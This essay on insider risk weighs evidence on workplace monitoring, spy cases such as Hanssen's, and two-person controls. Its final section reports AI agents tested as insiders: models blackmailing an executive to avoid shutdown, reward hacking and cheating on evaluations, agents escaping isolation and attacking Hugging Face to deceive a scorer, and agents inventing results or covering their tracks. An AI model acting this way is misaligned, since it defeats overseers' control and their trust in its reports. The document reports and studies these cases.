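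The published version, *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011), sounds much more favourable to Falk and Kosfeld. It reports that four repetitions with 476 subjects largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but that these costs were usually too small to cancel much of the benefit of imposing a minimum. The two verdicts can be reconciled, because some workers do give less when an employer restricts them, but an employer who imposes a minimum will not usually lose much by it. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair, although it does not count the unsuccessful attempt of 2007.

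The team also gave its subjects Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which described imaginary workplaces and asked how motivated people would feel in them. Their answers were similar to those in the original study, even though they had reacted less strongly to control than the original subjects when playing for money. To investigate, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 subjects and paid everyone a flat fee. This time, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits.

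So people's resentment of control seems to affect their choices more when nothing is at stake. An employer who asks staff how they would react to new monitoring software should expect the answers to exaggerate what they will do. But the flat-fee result may be a better guide to the parts of a job that nobody pays for separately. Staff rarely earn extra for mentioning a colleague's strange behaviour, or for reporting their own mistake before it causes harm. If they resent the employer, they can stop doing this without losing pay.

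### Call-centre workers who thought the checks had been relaxed

A field experiment at a company that ran telephone call centres suggests that employers would be wrong to trust everybody, even though control has hidden costs. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) used the experiment to test the "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. The bribe condition for Coinbase's support agents is based on the same idea.

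The employees phoned people to ask for donations and earned more if more people agreed to give, so an employee could gain by reporting a pledge that nobody had made. The company called some of the supposed donors back and penalised employees for false claims. During the experiment, it told employees at some sites about fewer of the false claims it had found, so they had reason to think it was checking less often. The company could still count how many claims were false.

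A significant fraction of the employees behaved as the model predicts and cheated more when checks seemed to become rarer, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour at all. Employees who felt that the company generally treated them badly were more likely to take advantage. The employees were doing a real job and did not know they were part of an experiment, so this is better evidence about workplaces than a game between strangers. However, they cheated by inventing pledges, which is very different from selling secrets.

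### Why both results can be true

Falk and Kosfeld's experiment mostly measured how people react to distrust. Workers in the game could not be caught doing anything wrong, so the minimum had no deterrent effect to offset the insult. The call-centre experiment measured how people react to a lower risk of punishment, because the company relaxed its checks without telling employees that it trusted them more, which gave them nothing to be grateful for. When an employer introduces monitoring, employees will usually react to both the distrust and the change in risk.

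Averages can also hide differences between workers. Suppose that 40 per cent of the workers in Falk and Kosfeld's game always give as little as they can, and that the other 60 per cent give 40 points when the employer sets no minimum. The average gift without a minimum is then 24 points, close to the actual average in all three versions of the game.

A minimum of 5 points raises the selfish group's gifts from 0 to 5, which adds 2 points to the overall average. The observed average fell to 12.2, so in this example the generous group must cut its gifts from 40 points to 17. A minimum of 20 adds 8 points through the selfish group, so the generous group only has to cut its gifts to 29 to produce the observed average of 25.4. These proportions are invented, but they show why an employer can gain from controlling some people and lose from controlling others.

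More generally, suppose a share h of workers would do the minimum, and a restriction gets an extra m out of each of them. If it also makes each of the others do d less, the employer gains only when:

**hm > (1 − h)d**

A bank whose tellers are mostly honest has a small h, so even a little resentment among the honest majority can outweigh what the bank gains by restricting the rest. The condition is easier to meet if the restriction is strong, which raises m, or if staff think it is reasonable, which lowers d. A token control may be the worst choice, because it shows distrust without preventing much.

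Monitoring can also affect work that nobody is watching. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* is a field experiment that measured theft as well as work quality and punctuality. The experimenters hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of their work for mistakes. Checking improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Whatever the penalties, it substantially reduced punctuality, which the experimenters did not reward or punish.

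About 10 per cent of the students stole, and monitoring their mistakes made no difference. Students may have come late because they resented the checks, but if so, they do not seem to have taken revenge by stealing. The checks did not deter theft either, but they were checks on accuracy, so students had little reason to think a theft would be exposed. With so few thieves, the experiment could also have missed a modest increase or decrease in theft.

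### Electronic monitoring and ordinary work

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring in many workplaces and laboratories, mostly as a way of managing performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined the results of 70 separate samples. They measured the link between monitoring and each outcome as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no link:

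| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Harmful or rule-breaking conduct | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and performance, though they had expected monitoring to improve it, as an earlier meta-analysis had found. Monitored staff were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and they broke the rules slightly more often.

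These effects are small. If an employer monitored only half its staff, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 54 per cent of the monitored half broke rules more than the typical employee, compared with about 46 per cent of the others.

It is also unclear whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking. All but one of the samples on this outcome came from studies outside the laboratory, which usually compare people who are already monitored to different degrees. A warehouse, for example, may install cameras because its stock keeps being stolen. The rule-breaking was also mostly minor, such as private internet use at work, and researchers learned about it from the employees or their colleagues. Siegel and colleagues suggest that staff who see monitoring as a breach of trust may misbehave to get even, which is plausible, but the correlation cannot confirm it.

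The correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking also varies a lot between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than the average correlation. If the true values follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less rule-breaking in roughly three out of ten settings. We would expect this if some workplaces have many people who respond to the risk of being caught and others have many who respond to the insult of being watched.

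Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions with more data in a second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had collected separate data.

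How an employer uses monitoring seems to matter. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 when monitoring came with performance targets and −0.08 when it did not, although the confidence intervals overlap. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave people feedback on their work and close to zero when it did not. An earlier version of the second meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that staff have better attitudes when employers monitor more openly and less invasively.

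Neither meta-analysis is a good test of security monitoring. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the research outside the laboratory took place in call centres. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Software that records file transfers may feel very different from software that counts how many calls someone answers. Recording file transfers also has a different purpose, and it succeeds if it catches one engineer copying chip designs, even if everyone's output stays the same.

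### What the law allows

Some of the practices that staff resent most are also restricted by law. American rules vary by state. Since May 2022, New York's Civil Rights Law has required private employers who monitor email, phone calls or internet use to give new staff written notice and have them acknowledge it. Employers do not have to show that the monitoring is necessary.

European courts ask more of employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It said national courts should ask whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a legitimate reason for it, and whether a less intrusive method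 would have worked.

Neither rule prevents a company from logging who opens its confidential files. But a European employer needs a better justification to read employees' messages than to record the names and sizes of the files they send. Giving notice has a drawback for security, because a thief also learns that the company is watching. The company can limit this by describing what it collects without revealing what triggers an alert. Notice can also help security, since monitoring deters only people who know about it.

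### A few people deterred, many people annoyed

These studies measured effort, stress and small acts of dishonesty. They did not measure whether monitoring prevents more cases of serious betrayal than it provokes, which is the important question for insider risk. There are good reasons to doubt that serious betrayal follows the same pattern, since most people who resent their employer's monitoring software will grumble or look for another job, and very few will sabotage a database.

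Monitoring would only have to turn a few people against the organisation to cancel out its benefit, though. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, 10 of whom would otherwise harm it, and new monitoring deters four of the 10. If the monitoring also makes four of the other 9,990 so bitter that they turn against the organisation, the number of harmful insiders stays the same. Those four are about one in 2,500 of the other staff. The studies of rule-breaking that Siegel and colleagues combined had 2,815 people in total, so a change of this size would have produced about one extra saboteur across all of them. A researcher could not have distinguished that from chance, even if all the studies had looked for sabotage.

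It also matters who the insiders are, since the four whom monitoring deters may be professional spies and the four it provokes may be angry clerks, or the other way round. Monitoring can also catch people it fails to deter, as Google's logs eventually helped to catch Linwei Ding. The research on the hidden costs of control is therefore no reason for an employer to stop watching its most sensitive systems. But more monitoring may not always be safer, and its drawbacks may go beyond having to pay analysts to read the alerts.

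The studies offer some guidance on how to monitor. Restrictions probably cause less resentment if they are fixed rules that apply to everyone, including managers. For example, a two-person rule for deleting a government database singles out an engineer as untrustworthy if a supervisor imposes it only on them, but not if it applies to the whole team. It also makes sense to use a few strong controls on the actions that could do the most harm, and to drop weak ones that irritate everybody. This advice goes further than the evidence, which comes from a game with points, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

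Employers should also keep security monitoring separate from performance management. If managers use security logs to find out who starts work late, staff have a reason to interfere with the logs. Google's office attendance rule led employees to falsify badge records by swiping in for one another. Using security data to manage performance may also reduce job satisfaction, which tends to be lower among staff with performance targets.

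Fair treatment probably matters more than the design of the software. At the call centres, employees who felt well treated were less likely to exploit weaker checks, so an employer with good staff relations can check less. Sabotage often follows a bad event at work, so an employer should also avoid introducing intrusive monitoring in the same month as a round of dismissals. Some people already have a grievance then, and the employer most needs their colleagues to report concerns.

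An organisation can measure for itself how much goodwill it loses by monitoring staff. It could introduce new monitoring software in half its teams, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. During those six months, it could compare how many people in each group resign, how many report their own mistakes, and how often they pass on concerns about colleagues. If reports of concerns fell sharply in the monitored teams, the organisation might be losing better information than the software collects.

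## Robert Hanssen: an insider who knew the controls

The people who run a monitoring system learn what it records and which records nobody reads. Robert Hanssen had this knowledge. He worked for the FBI from 1976 to 2001, mostly in counterintelligence units that tried to catch Soviet and Russian spies, and he spied for Moscow for much of that time. His betrayals contributed to the execution of at least three people who had secretly helped the United States.

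### Two decades of spying, with breaks

Hanssen began spying in November 1979, when he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, while on duty in New York. He stopped in 1981, after his wife found him reading a message from the GRU in their basement. In October 1985 he offered his services to the KGB and worked for it until 1991. He started again in 1999, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003).

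In a second inquiry, the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs estimated that Hanssen passed on 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks (*A Review of FBI Security Programs*, 2002). He received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

Much of Hanssen's spying took little skill. While he was still on a criminal squad in New York, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage cases. Later he copied documents on FBI photocopiers and walked out with them. In the late 1980s he told a Soviet defector things the defector should not have known. Hanssen's colleagues then tried informally to keep sensitive material from him, but nobody recorded the incident, whereas Jack Teixeira's superiors wrote memos about his conduct.

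### Searching for his own name

From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at the State Department, where the work took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him. He had a computer connected to the FBI's case database, and he used it to search for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. These searches might well have revealed any FBI investigation of him, so he was reassured when nothing came up.

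In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation. The FBI had meant to keep the investigation's documents out of the database, but staff had uploaded many by mistake. The spy the investigators were looking for was Hanssen, but they suspected a CIA officer. Hanssen learned the officer's name within a day and decided to warn the Russians. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Hanssen went back to spying for two reasons, this discovery and debt.

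The database kept a log of searches, but the FBI checked it only after someone had made an allegation. Both inquiries concluded that routine audits would have drawn attention to Hanssen. Their conclusion is persuasive because a computer can easily compare each search with the user's own name and address. Some honest agents may look themselves up out of curiosity, but very few would also search for the places where a spy had left packages.

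Hanssen might have searched more carefully if he had known someone was reading the log. In 1993, after a clumsy attempt to resume contact with the GRU, he asked other FBI employees to run searches on the officer he had approached. He could also have asked colleagues to run the searches for his drop sites.

### Why nobody examined him

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test. Bunn and Sagan, citing a biography by David Wise, add that he knew which job moves within the bureau would have required one and avoided them. After Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, FBI counterintelligence managers proposed random polygraphs. Their superiors refused, largely because they feared false positives. That concern was sensible, but they also left other security gaps open.

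Hanssen told the inspector general that having to disclose his finances properly would have deterred him more than any other measure. He had put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The bureau reinvestigated his background only once, in 1996. The investigators did not interview him and had no access to his credit reports.

Several people came close to exposing him. In 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck told a supervisor, who dismissed the report, partly because no rule required him to pass it on. In 1992 Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers, became nervous and reported it himself, saying he had done it to demonstrate poor security, and nobody questioned him. Some years later FBI specialists found a password-breaking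 program on his computer, and he said he had needed it to install a colour printer. His reputation for being good with computers made both excuses easier to believe.

Bunn and Sagan treat Hanssen as the best example of an insider who worked around security measures. The inspector general, however, described much of his spying as reckless. Hanssen once used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, and the inspector general thought he escaped detection because the bureau's security was poor. The two accounts are compatible, because Hanssen's most useful knowledge about the FBI's controls was that the bureau seldom applied them.

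### The wrong suspect at the wrong agency

In 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources in the KGB. A task force tried to find out who in the bureau had known about them, but failed because the FBI had kept poor records and let too many people see the files. The task force reported in 1987 that it had no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but given these problems, that was little reason to think there wasn't one.

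In 1991 the FBI and CIA set up a joint team to explain these and other losses. Its report two years later listed 40 CIA employees who had access to the betrayed operations, but no comparable list for the FBI. Ames was one of the 40, and he had independently betrayed the same two KGB officers. His arrest therefore explained losses that Hanssen had also helped to cause.

Other losses remained unexplained, so the FBI kept looking for a spy and settled on a CIA officer. The inspector general thought this a reasonable place to start. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence, but the squad grew more certain of his guilt, partly because he sometimes behaved suspiciously. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a major spy, although several senior FBI managers doubted that he was. The bureau was making the "not in my organization" assumption. It did not open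 even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee as part of this search, although in the same decade it caught another of its own agents, Earl Pitts, who had spied for Moscow.

The evidence that exposed Hanssen came from outside the FBI's own controls. In late 2000 the bureau obtained a recording from a source in Russian intelligence, and Hanssen's colleagues recognised his voice on it, according to ClearanceJobs. The FBI promoted him to a senior job at headquarters so that it could watch him. On 18 February 2001, two months before he was due to retire, agents arrested him after he left a package for the Russians. A judge sentenced him to life in prison, and the FBI cleared the CIA officer.

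The FBI then introduced regular polygraphs and began work on financial disclosure. But when the attacks of 11 September 2001 came seven months after the arrest, its managers removed some access restrictions from the database Hanssen had used, because the restrictions were slowing the investigation into the attacks. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs accepted that this might make operational sense, but criticised the managers for barely consulting their own security staff.

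### Nathan Laatsch and the insider threat office

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025) reports that his work included setting up the monitoring of DIA computer users, some of whom were under secret internal investigation. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, reportedly Germany's, offering classified information because he objected to the Trump administration.

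An FBI agent replied, posing as an official of that government. Laatsch then copied documents by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his socks and lunch box. Many of the documents took 40 to 60 minutes each to copy, but this way he avoided printing or downloading anything. According to ClearanceJobs's account of his plea, he told the agent that the DIA would find it hard to open a case on him without his knowledge, because it would have to change his permissions and he would notice.

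He may have been right about the DIA's software, but the FBI was running the investigation, and he had no access to the FBI's systems. Agents watched him leave a thumb drive in a Virginia park on 1 May 2025 and arrested him on 29 May. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and his sentencing is due on 27 January 2027 (Gokmen, 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*). His plea agreement recommends a sentence of 11 to 18 years (SC Media, *Former DIA IT specialist pleads guilty to attempting to leak classified information*).

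The investigation began after the foreign government tipped off the Americans about his email. A hostile government would have kept quiet, and it is not clear that the DIA would then have noticed him writing in a notebook.

Someone therefore has to watch the people who do the monitoring. Each layer of watchers can have less access than the one below it. For example, a person who audits searches of a case database needs to see who searched for what, but does not need to open the cases. Two offices can also audit each other, so the chain of watchers does not have to go on for ever. Making the auditors independent is harder. In 2003 the inspector general complained that the FBI still left audits of its database to the agents in charge of each case, and recommended extra checks on employees with unusually broad access.

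### Guards who steal

Physical guards present the same difficulty. They committed 41 per cent of insider crimes at guarded sites, according to *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Department of Energy. *Insider Crime* covered 62 crimes, such as robberies and sabotage, that might resemble an attack on a nuclear facility. In many cases the security routines seemed adequate but the guards had not followed them.

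The 41 per cent figure is weaker than it looks. It represents at most 25 crimes, because only some of the 62 targets had guards. The researchers started with 97 incidents but dropped 22, mainly because too little was known about them, and another 13 because the organisations, mostly banks and armoured-car companies, would not cooperate. They also did not report what share of the staff at these sites were guards. If guards made up 41 per cent of the people who could reach the goods at night, they would be no more dishonest than anyone else. The study does show that guards often commit such crimes, so a site cannot leave them off its list of possible thieves.

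### Requiring a second person

If an organisation cannot identify the corrupt guard or administrator, it can try to make sure that nobody can do serious harm alone. One way is the two-person rule. Another is separation of duties, which gives the steps of a process to different people. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who adds new suppliers should not also be able to approve payments, or she could invent a supplier and pay herself.

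Suppose one person in 100 is corrupt. If partners are corrupt independently of each other, the chance that both are corrupt is 1/100 × 1/100, or one pair in 10,000. But if a corrupt person's partner is corrupt one time in ten, the chance is 1/100 × 1/10, or one pair in 1,000. The rule still helps, but corrupt pairs are ten times as common as the first calculation suggests.

A correlation of only about 0.09 between partners, which most people would call negligible, is enough to raise the figure from one pair in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Such a correlation can arise because friends ask to work the same shift, managers hire people they already know, or a corrupt employee recruits a colleague. Partners may also be exposed to the same pressure. The robbers of the Northern Bank coerced both managers at once, and Indira Gandhi's two killers were angry about the same attack on a temple. If two partners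 always made the same choice, as two identical copies of one AI model might, the second would add no protection against corruption.

Honest partners also make mistakes. Let p be the share of people who are corrupt, r the chance that a corrupt person's partner is corrupt too, and u the chance that an honest partner approves a harmful action without noticing. The chance that someone is corrupt and gets the action past their partner is:

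**p × (r + (1 − r) × u)**

With p at one in 100, this gives:

| Chance that the partner is corrupt | Honest partners notice everything | Honest partners miss one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 480 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 360 |

Once honest partners miss one harmful action in five, having some corrupt partners makes much less difference. An organisation worried about conspiracies may therefore gain more by giving the second person time to read what they are approving than by trying to prevent collusion.

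This is difficult with systems administrators, who can often copy files, change permissions and alter logs. Edward Snowden was an administrator when he took secrets from the National Security Agency, which was still "reeling" from the leaks three years later, according to Fortune (2016). Suppose an agency has 1,000 administrators who each take 20 sensitive actions a day, and a colleague needs two minutes to check each action. The checks would require the equivalent of about 93 full-time staff, and the colleagues would probably soon start approving requests without reading them. If the agency required checks for only one action a day per administrator, such as copying files to a removable drive, it would need the equivalent of about five.

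A second approver could have interrupted bulk copying like Snowden's, but would have done little to stop Laatsch, who only had to write down the contents of documents he was allowed to open.

### How often insiders conspire

Bunn and Sagan's figure of about 10 per cent for crimes by groups of insiders comes from the same RAND database, so it represents about six cases. It is a share of known crimes and does not measure how often a corrupt person's partner is also corrupt. It may also understate the danger where a two-person rule applies, because many of the thieves in the database could steal alone, so they had no reason to look for an accomplice. Hoffman and colleagues warned that their cases do not represent all conspiracies.

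In 1998, according to Bunn and Sagan, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities conspired to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The Russian security service said it had stopped them.

Employers can probably make conspiracies harder by changing the pairs often and at random, provided that honest staff report attempts to recruit them. Rotation does make it more likely that two corrupt employees will be paired at some point. If one person in 100 is corrupt, a corrupt employee with a new partner every working day has a 92 per cent chance of being paired with another corrupt employee within a year, compared with 1 per cent for one with a permanent partner. But neither will know that the other is corrupt, and asking is dangerous because 99 partners in 100 are honest and might report it. Daily changes also give them little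 time to build the trust that a conspiracy needs.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Sagan gives three reasons why adding backups can make a system less safe. The first is common-mode error, in which a backup causes the whole system to fail, as when an extra guard turns out to be a thief. The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do it. For example, a lone guard who checks 90 per cent of alarms misses 10 per cent, but if a second guard joins him and each independently checks only 60 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent. The third is overcompensation, in which managers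 take more risks because they feel safer.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not. A simulation can show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

Two replies appeared alongside Sagan's article. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn agreed that guards affect one another's performance and thought the problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a critical task. In *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), Apostolakis objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred an approach based on estimates of risk.

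A rough estimate of this kind supports Sagan under some conditions. Suppose there are 10,000 similar sites, and outsiders try to rob one in ten of them each year. Each guard has an even chance of stopping a robbery, one guard in 100 is corrupt, and a corrupt guard can steal alone and eventually does:

| Guards at each site | Sites robbed by outsiders | Sites with a corrupt guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
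| 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 250 | 199 | 449 |
| 3 | 125 | 297 | 422 |
| 4 | 63 | 394 | 457 |
| 6 | 16 | 585 | 601 |

Three guards are best here, and six are no better than one. If outsiders attacked every site every year, six would be best, so Sagan's warning matters most where outside attacks are rare.

The risk of theft also depends on what one guard can do alone. If a theft required two guards, and guards were corrupt independently of each other, only about 15 of the 10,000 sites with six guards would have enough corrupt guards, instead of 585. A site should therefore make sure that no guard can open the vault alone before it adds more guards.

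## AI agents tested in the insider's position

AI agents are AI systems that use tools and access to take actions. They can read files, run code, browse the internet and work with other agents, and they now have some of the same access as guards, clerks and administrators. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

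An AI agent can cause harm by mistake, as a careless employee can, or through misalignment, which means pursuing goals or taking actions that its developers or users did not intend. Researchers look for misalignment by giving AI models an insider's access in fictional workplaces and recording what they do.

### What AI agents can reach in 2026

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum written mainly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the Pentagon now runs AI models on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people use its GenAI.mil platform, where staff can build AI agents and let them work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. The memorandum also cites press reports that the National Security Agency uses AI models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, and that the American armed forces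 use AI to identify and rank targets in live operations.

The number of users is a poor measure of how much the AI can do alone, because many of the 1.3 million may only ask a chatbot questions. A chatbot that can only answer cannot delete a database. Only the AI agents resemble an employee with a login. Most American insider risk rules define an insider as a person, so the programmes built on them may not cover AI agents.

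The best-documented commercial users of AI agents are AI companies. In a letter to the British prime minister, published on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders described how much work agents now do at these companies, according to Inc. Russia. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February.

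Many of these figures are the companies' own estimates, but they suggest that a person can check only a little of the work. Six eight-hour days come to 48 hours, so a researcher who spent an hour a day checking would have 75 seconds for each hour of work.

### The blackmail experiment of June 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues tested 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked for an invented company, where it had a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that the executive was having an affair. Lynch and colleagues counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive changed the plan.

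| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the gap between the last three models is too small to show a real difference. In this scenario, the company was about to replace the model and had also adopted aims that conflicted with the model's goal. When the researchers tested these pressures separately, each was enough to make some models misbehave. With neither pressure, the models left the executive alone.

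A second scenario tested whether models would leak confidential designs to a rival firm whose aims matched their own goal, and every model did so in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues then added plain instructions, such as not to use personal information as leverage, which made misconduct less common but did not stop it.

Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to say in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. This is the study's most worrying result, because it suggests that a model may behave well mainly when it thinks it is being tested. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, so whatever led it to say that some runs were tests may also have led it to behave better in them.

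### Was the scenario too contrived?

The invented company gave the model a secret, a deadline and almost nobody to appeal to. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might treat this as a story and write the expected next scene. Lynch and colleagues conceded that they had deliberately limited the model's options and put the important facts close together, and that they knew of no such case in real use. They replied that models from competing developers had behaved in similar ways, and that many had written in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead. Pistillo and colleagues also accept that conduct in a hostile test may not carry over to real work, but think it shows what models are capable of.

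Both sides have a point, because the experiment measured what models do in a rare situation but not how rare that situation is. Suppose a company gives AI agents a million tasks a year, and one in 100,000, or ten a year, exposes an agent to both a threat and a usable secret. If the agents resorted to blackmail as often as DeepSeek-R1 did in the experiment, the company could expect about eight attempts a year. If a newer model did so in 1 per cent of such situations, the company could expect one attempt every ten years.

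A more recent study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), used the same scenario to test whether believing the situation is real changes what a model does. The researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to accept statements in a marked part of the prompt as true. Telling these models that the situation was real did not clearly change how often they chose blackmail. Changing a model's belief is a better test of the belief's effect than asking the model what it believes, but these models rarely mentioned being tested, so there was little suspicion to remove. Giving the model a goal of putting results before ethics did increase blackmail, but only when the goal appeared in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions.

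*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports much more reassuring results from another workplace test. Four leading models worked as coding assistants inside an AI lab, where they could have sabotaged safety research, but the researchers confirmed no sabotage. Two Claude models often refused to do some of the work. This is inconvenient, but an employer can see a refusal and give the task to someone else.

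### Models that cheat to finish a task

Most tests in 2026 look for misconduct more ordinary than blackmail. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five broke the rules to reach the goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models both identified their conduct and called it wrong less than half the time. The more capable models were no more likely to cheat, so AISI thinks training matters more than ability.

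A benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan supports this, because its results differ enormously between current models. It measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. A model can learn this in training if it receives a reward for passing a check, whether or not it did the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the best results, and the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* gives the worst:

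| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because AI agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 33 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 50 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance would be 88 per cent. These figures are likely too high for everyday work, because real opportunities are probably less tempting than those in the benchmark, which has only 25 scenarios.

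### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 cheating of this kind led to a real attack. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of computer security problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

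*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged some 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some of the problems the agents had been given may have been impossible to solve, and the agents had concluded that they were. They had found a way to produce the right answers improperly, but expected the automated scorer to reject them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

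OpenAI was very late to notice its AI agents' role in the attack. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Misalignment explains this attack better than error does. The AI agents understood their task, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. OpenAI also called their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The agents were trying to get a passing score, a much more mundane aim than survival, which was at stake in the blackmail scenario. Wells Fargo bankers had a similar aim when they invented accounts to meet their targets.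 People at OpenAI also made mistakes by setting tasks that may have had no solution and relying on monitoring that failed to alert them.

These AI agents were still being tested, but agents in everyday use have also misbehaved, mostly in ways the public hears little about. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of agents that AI companies use internally, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or covering their tracks. The count alone doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because that depends on how many tasks they carried out, and it leaves out any incident that nobody noticed.

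### An alert disabled by mistake

One case inside OpenAI looks much more like an error. A user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*.

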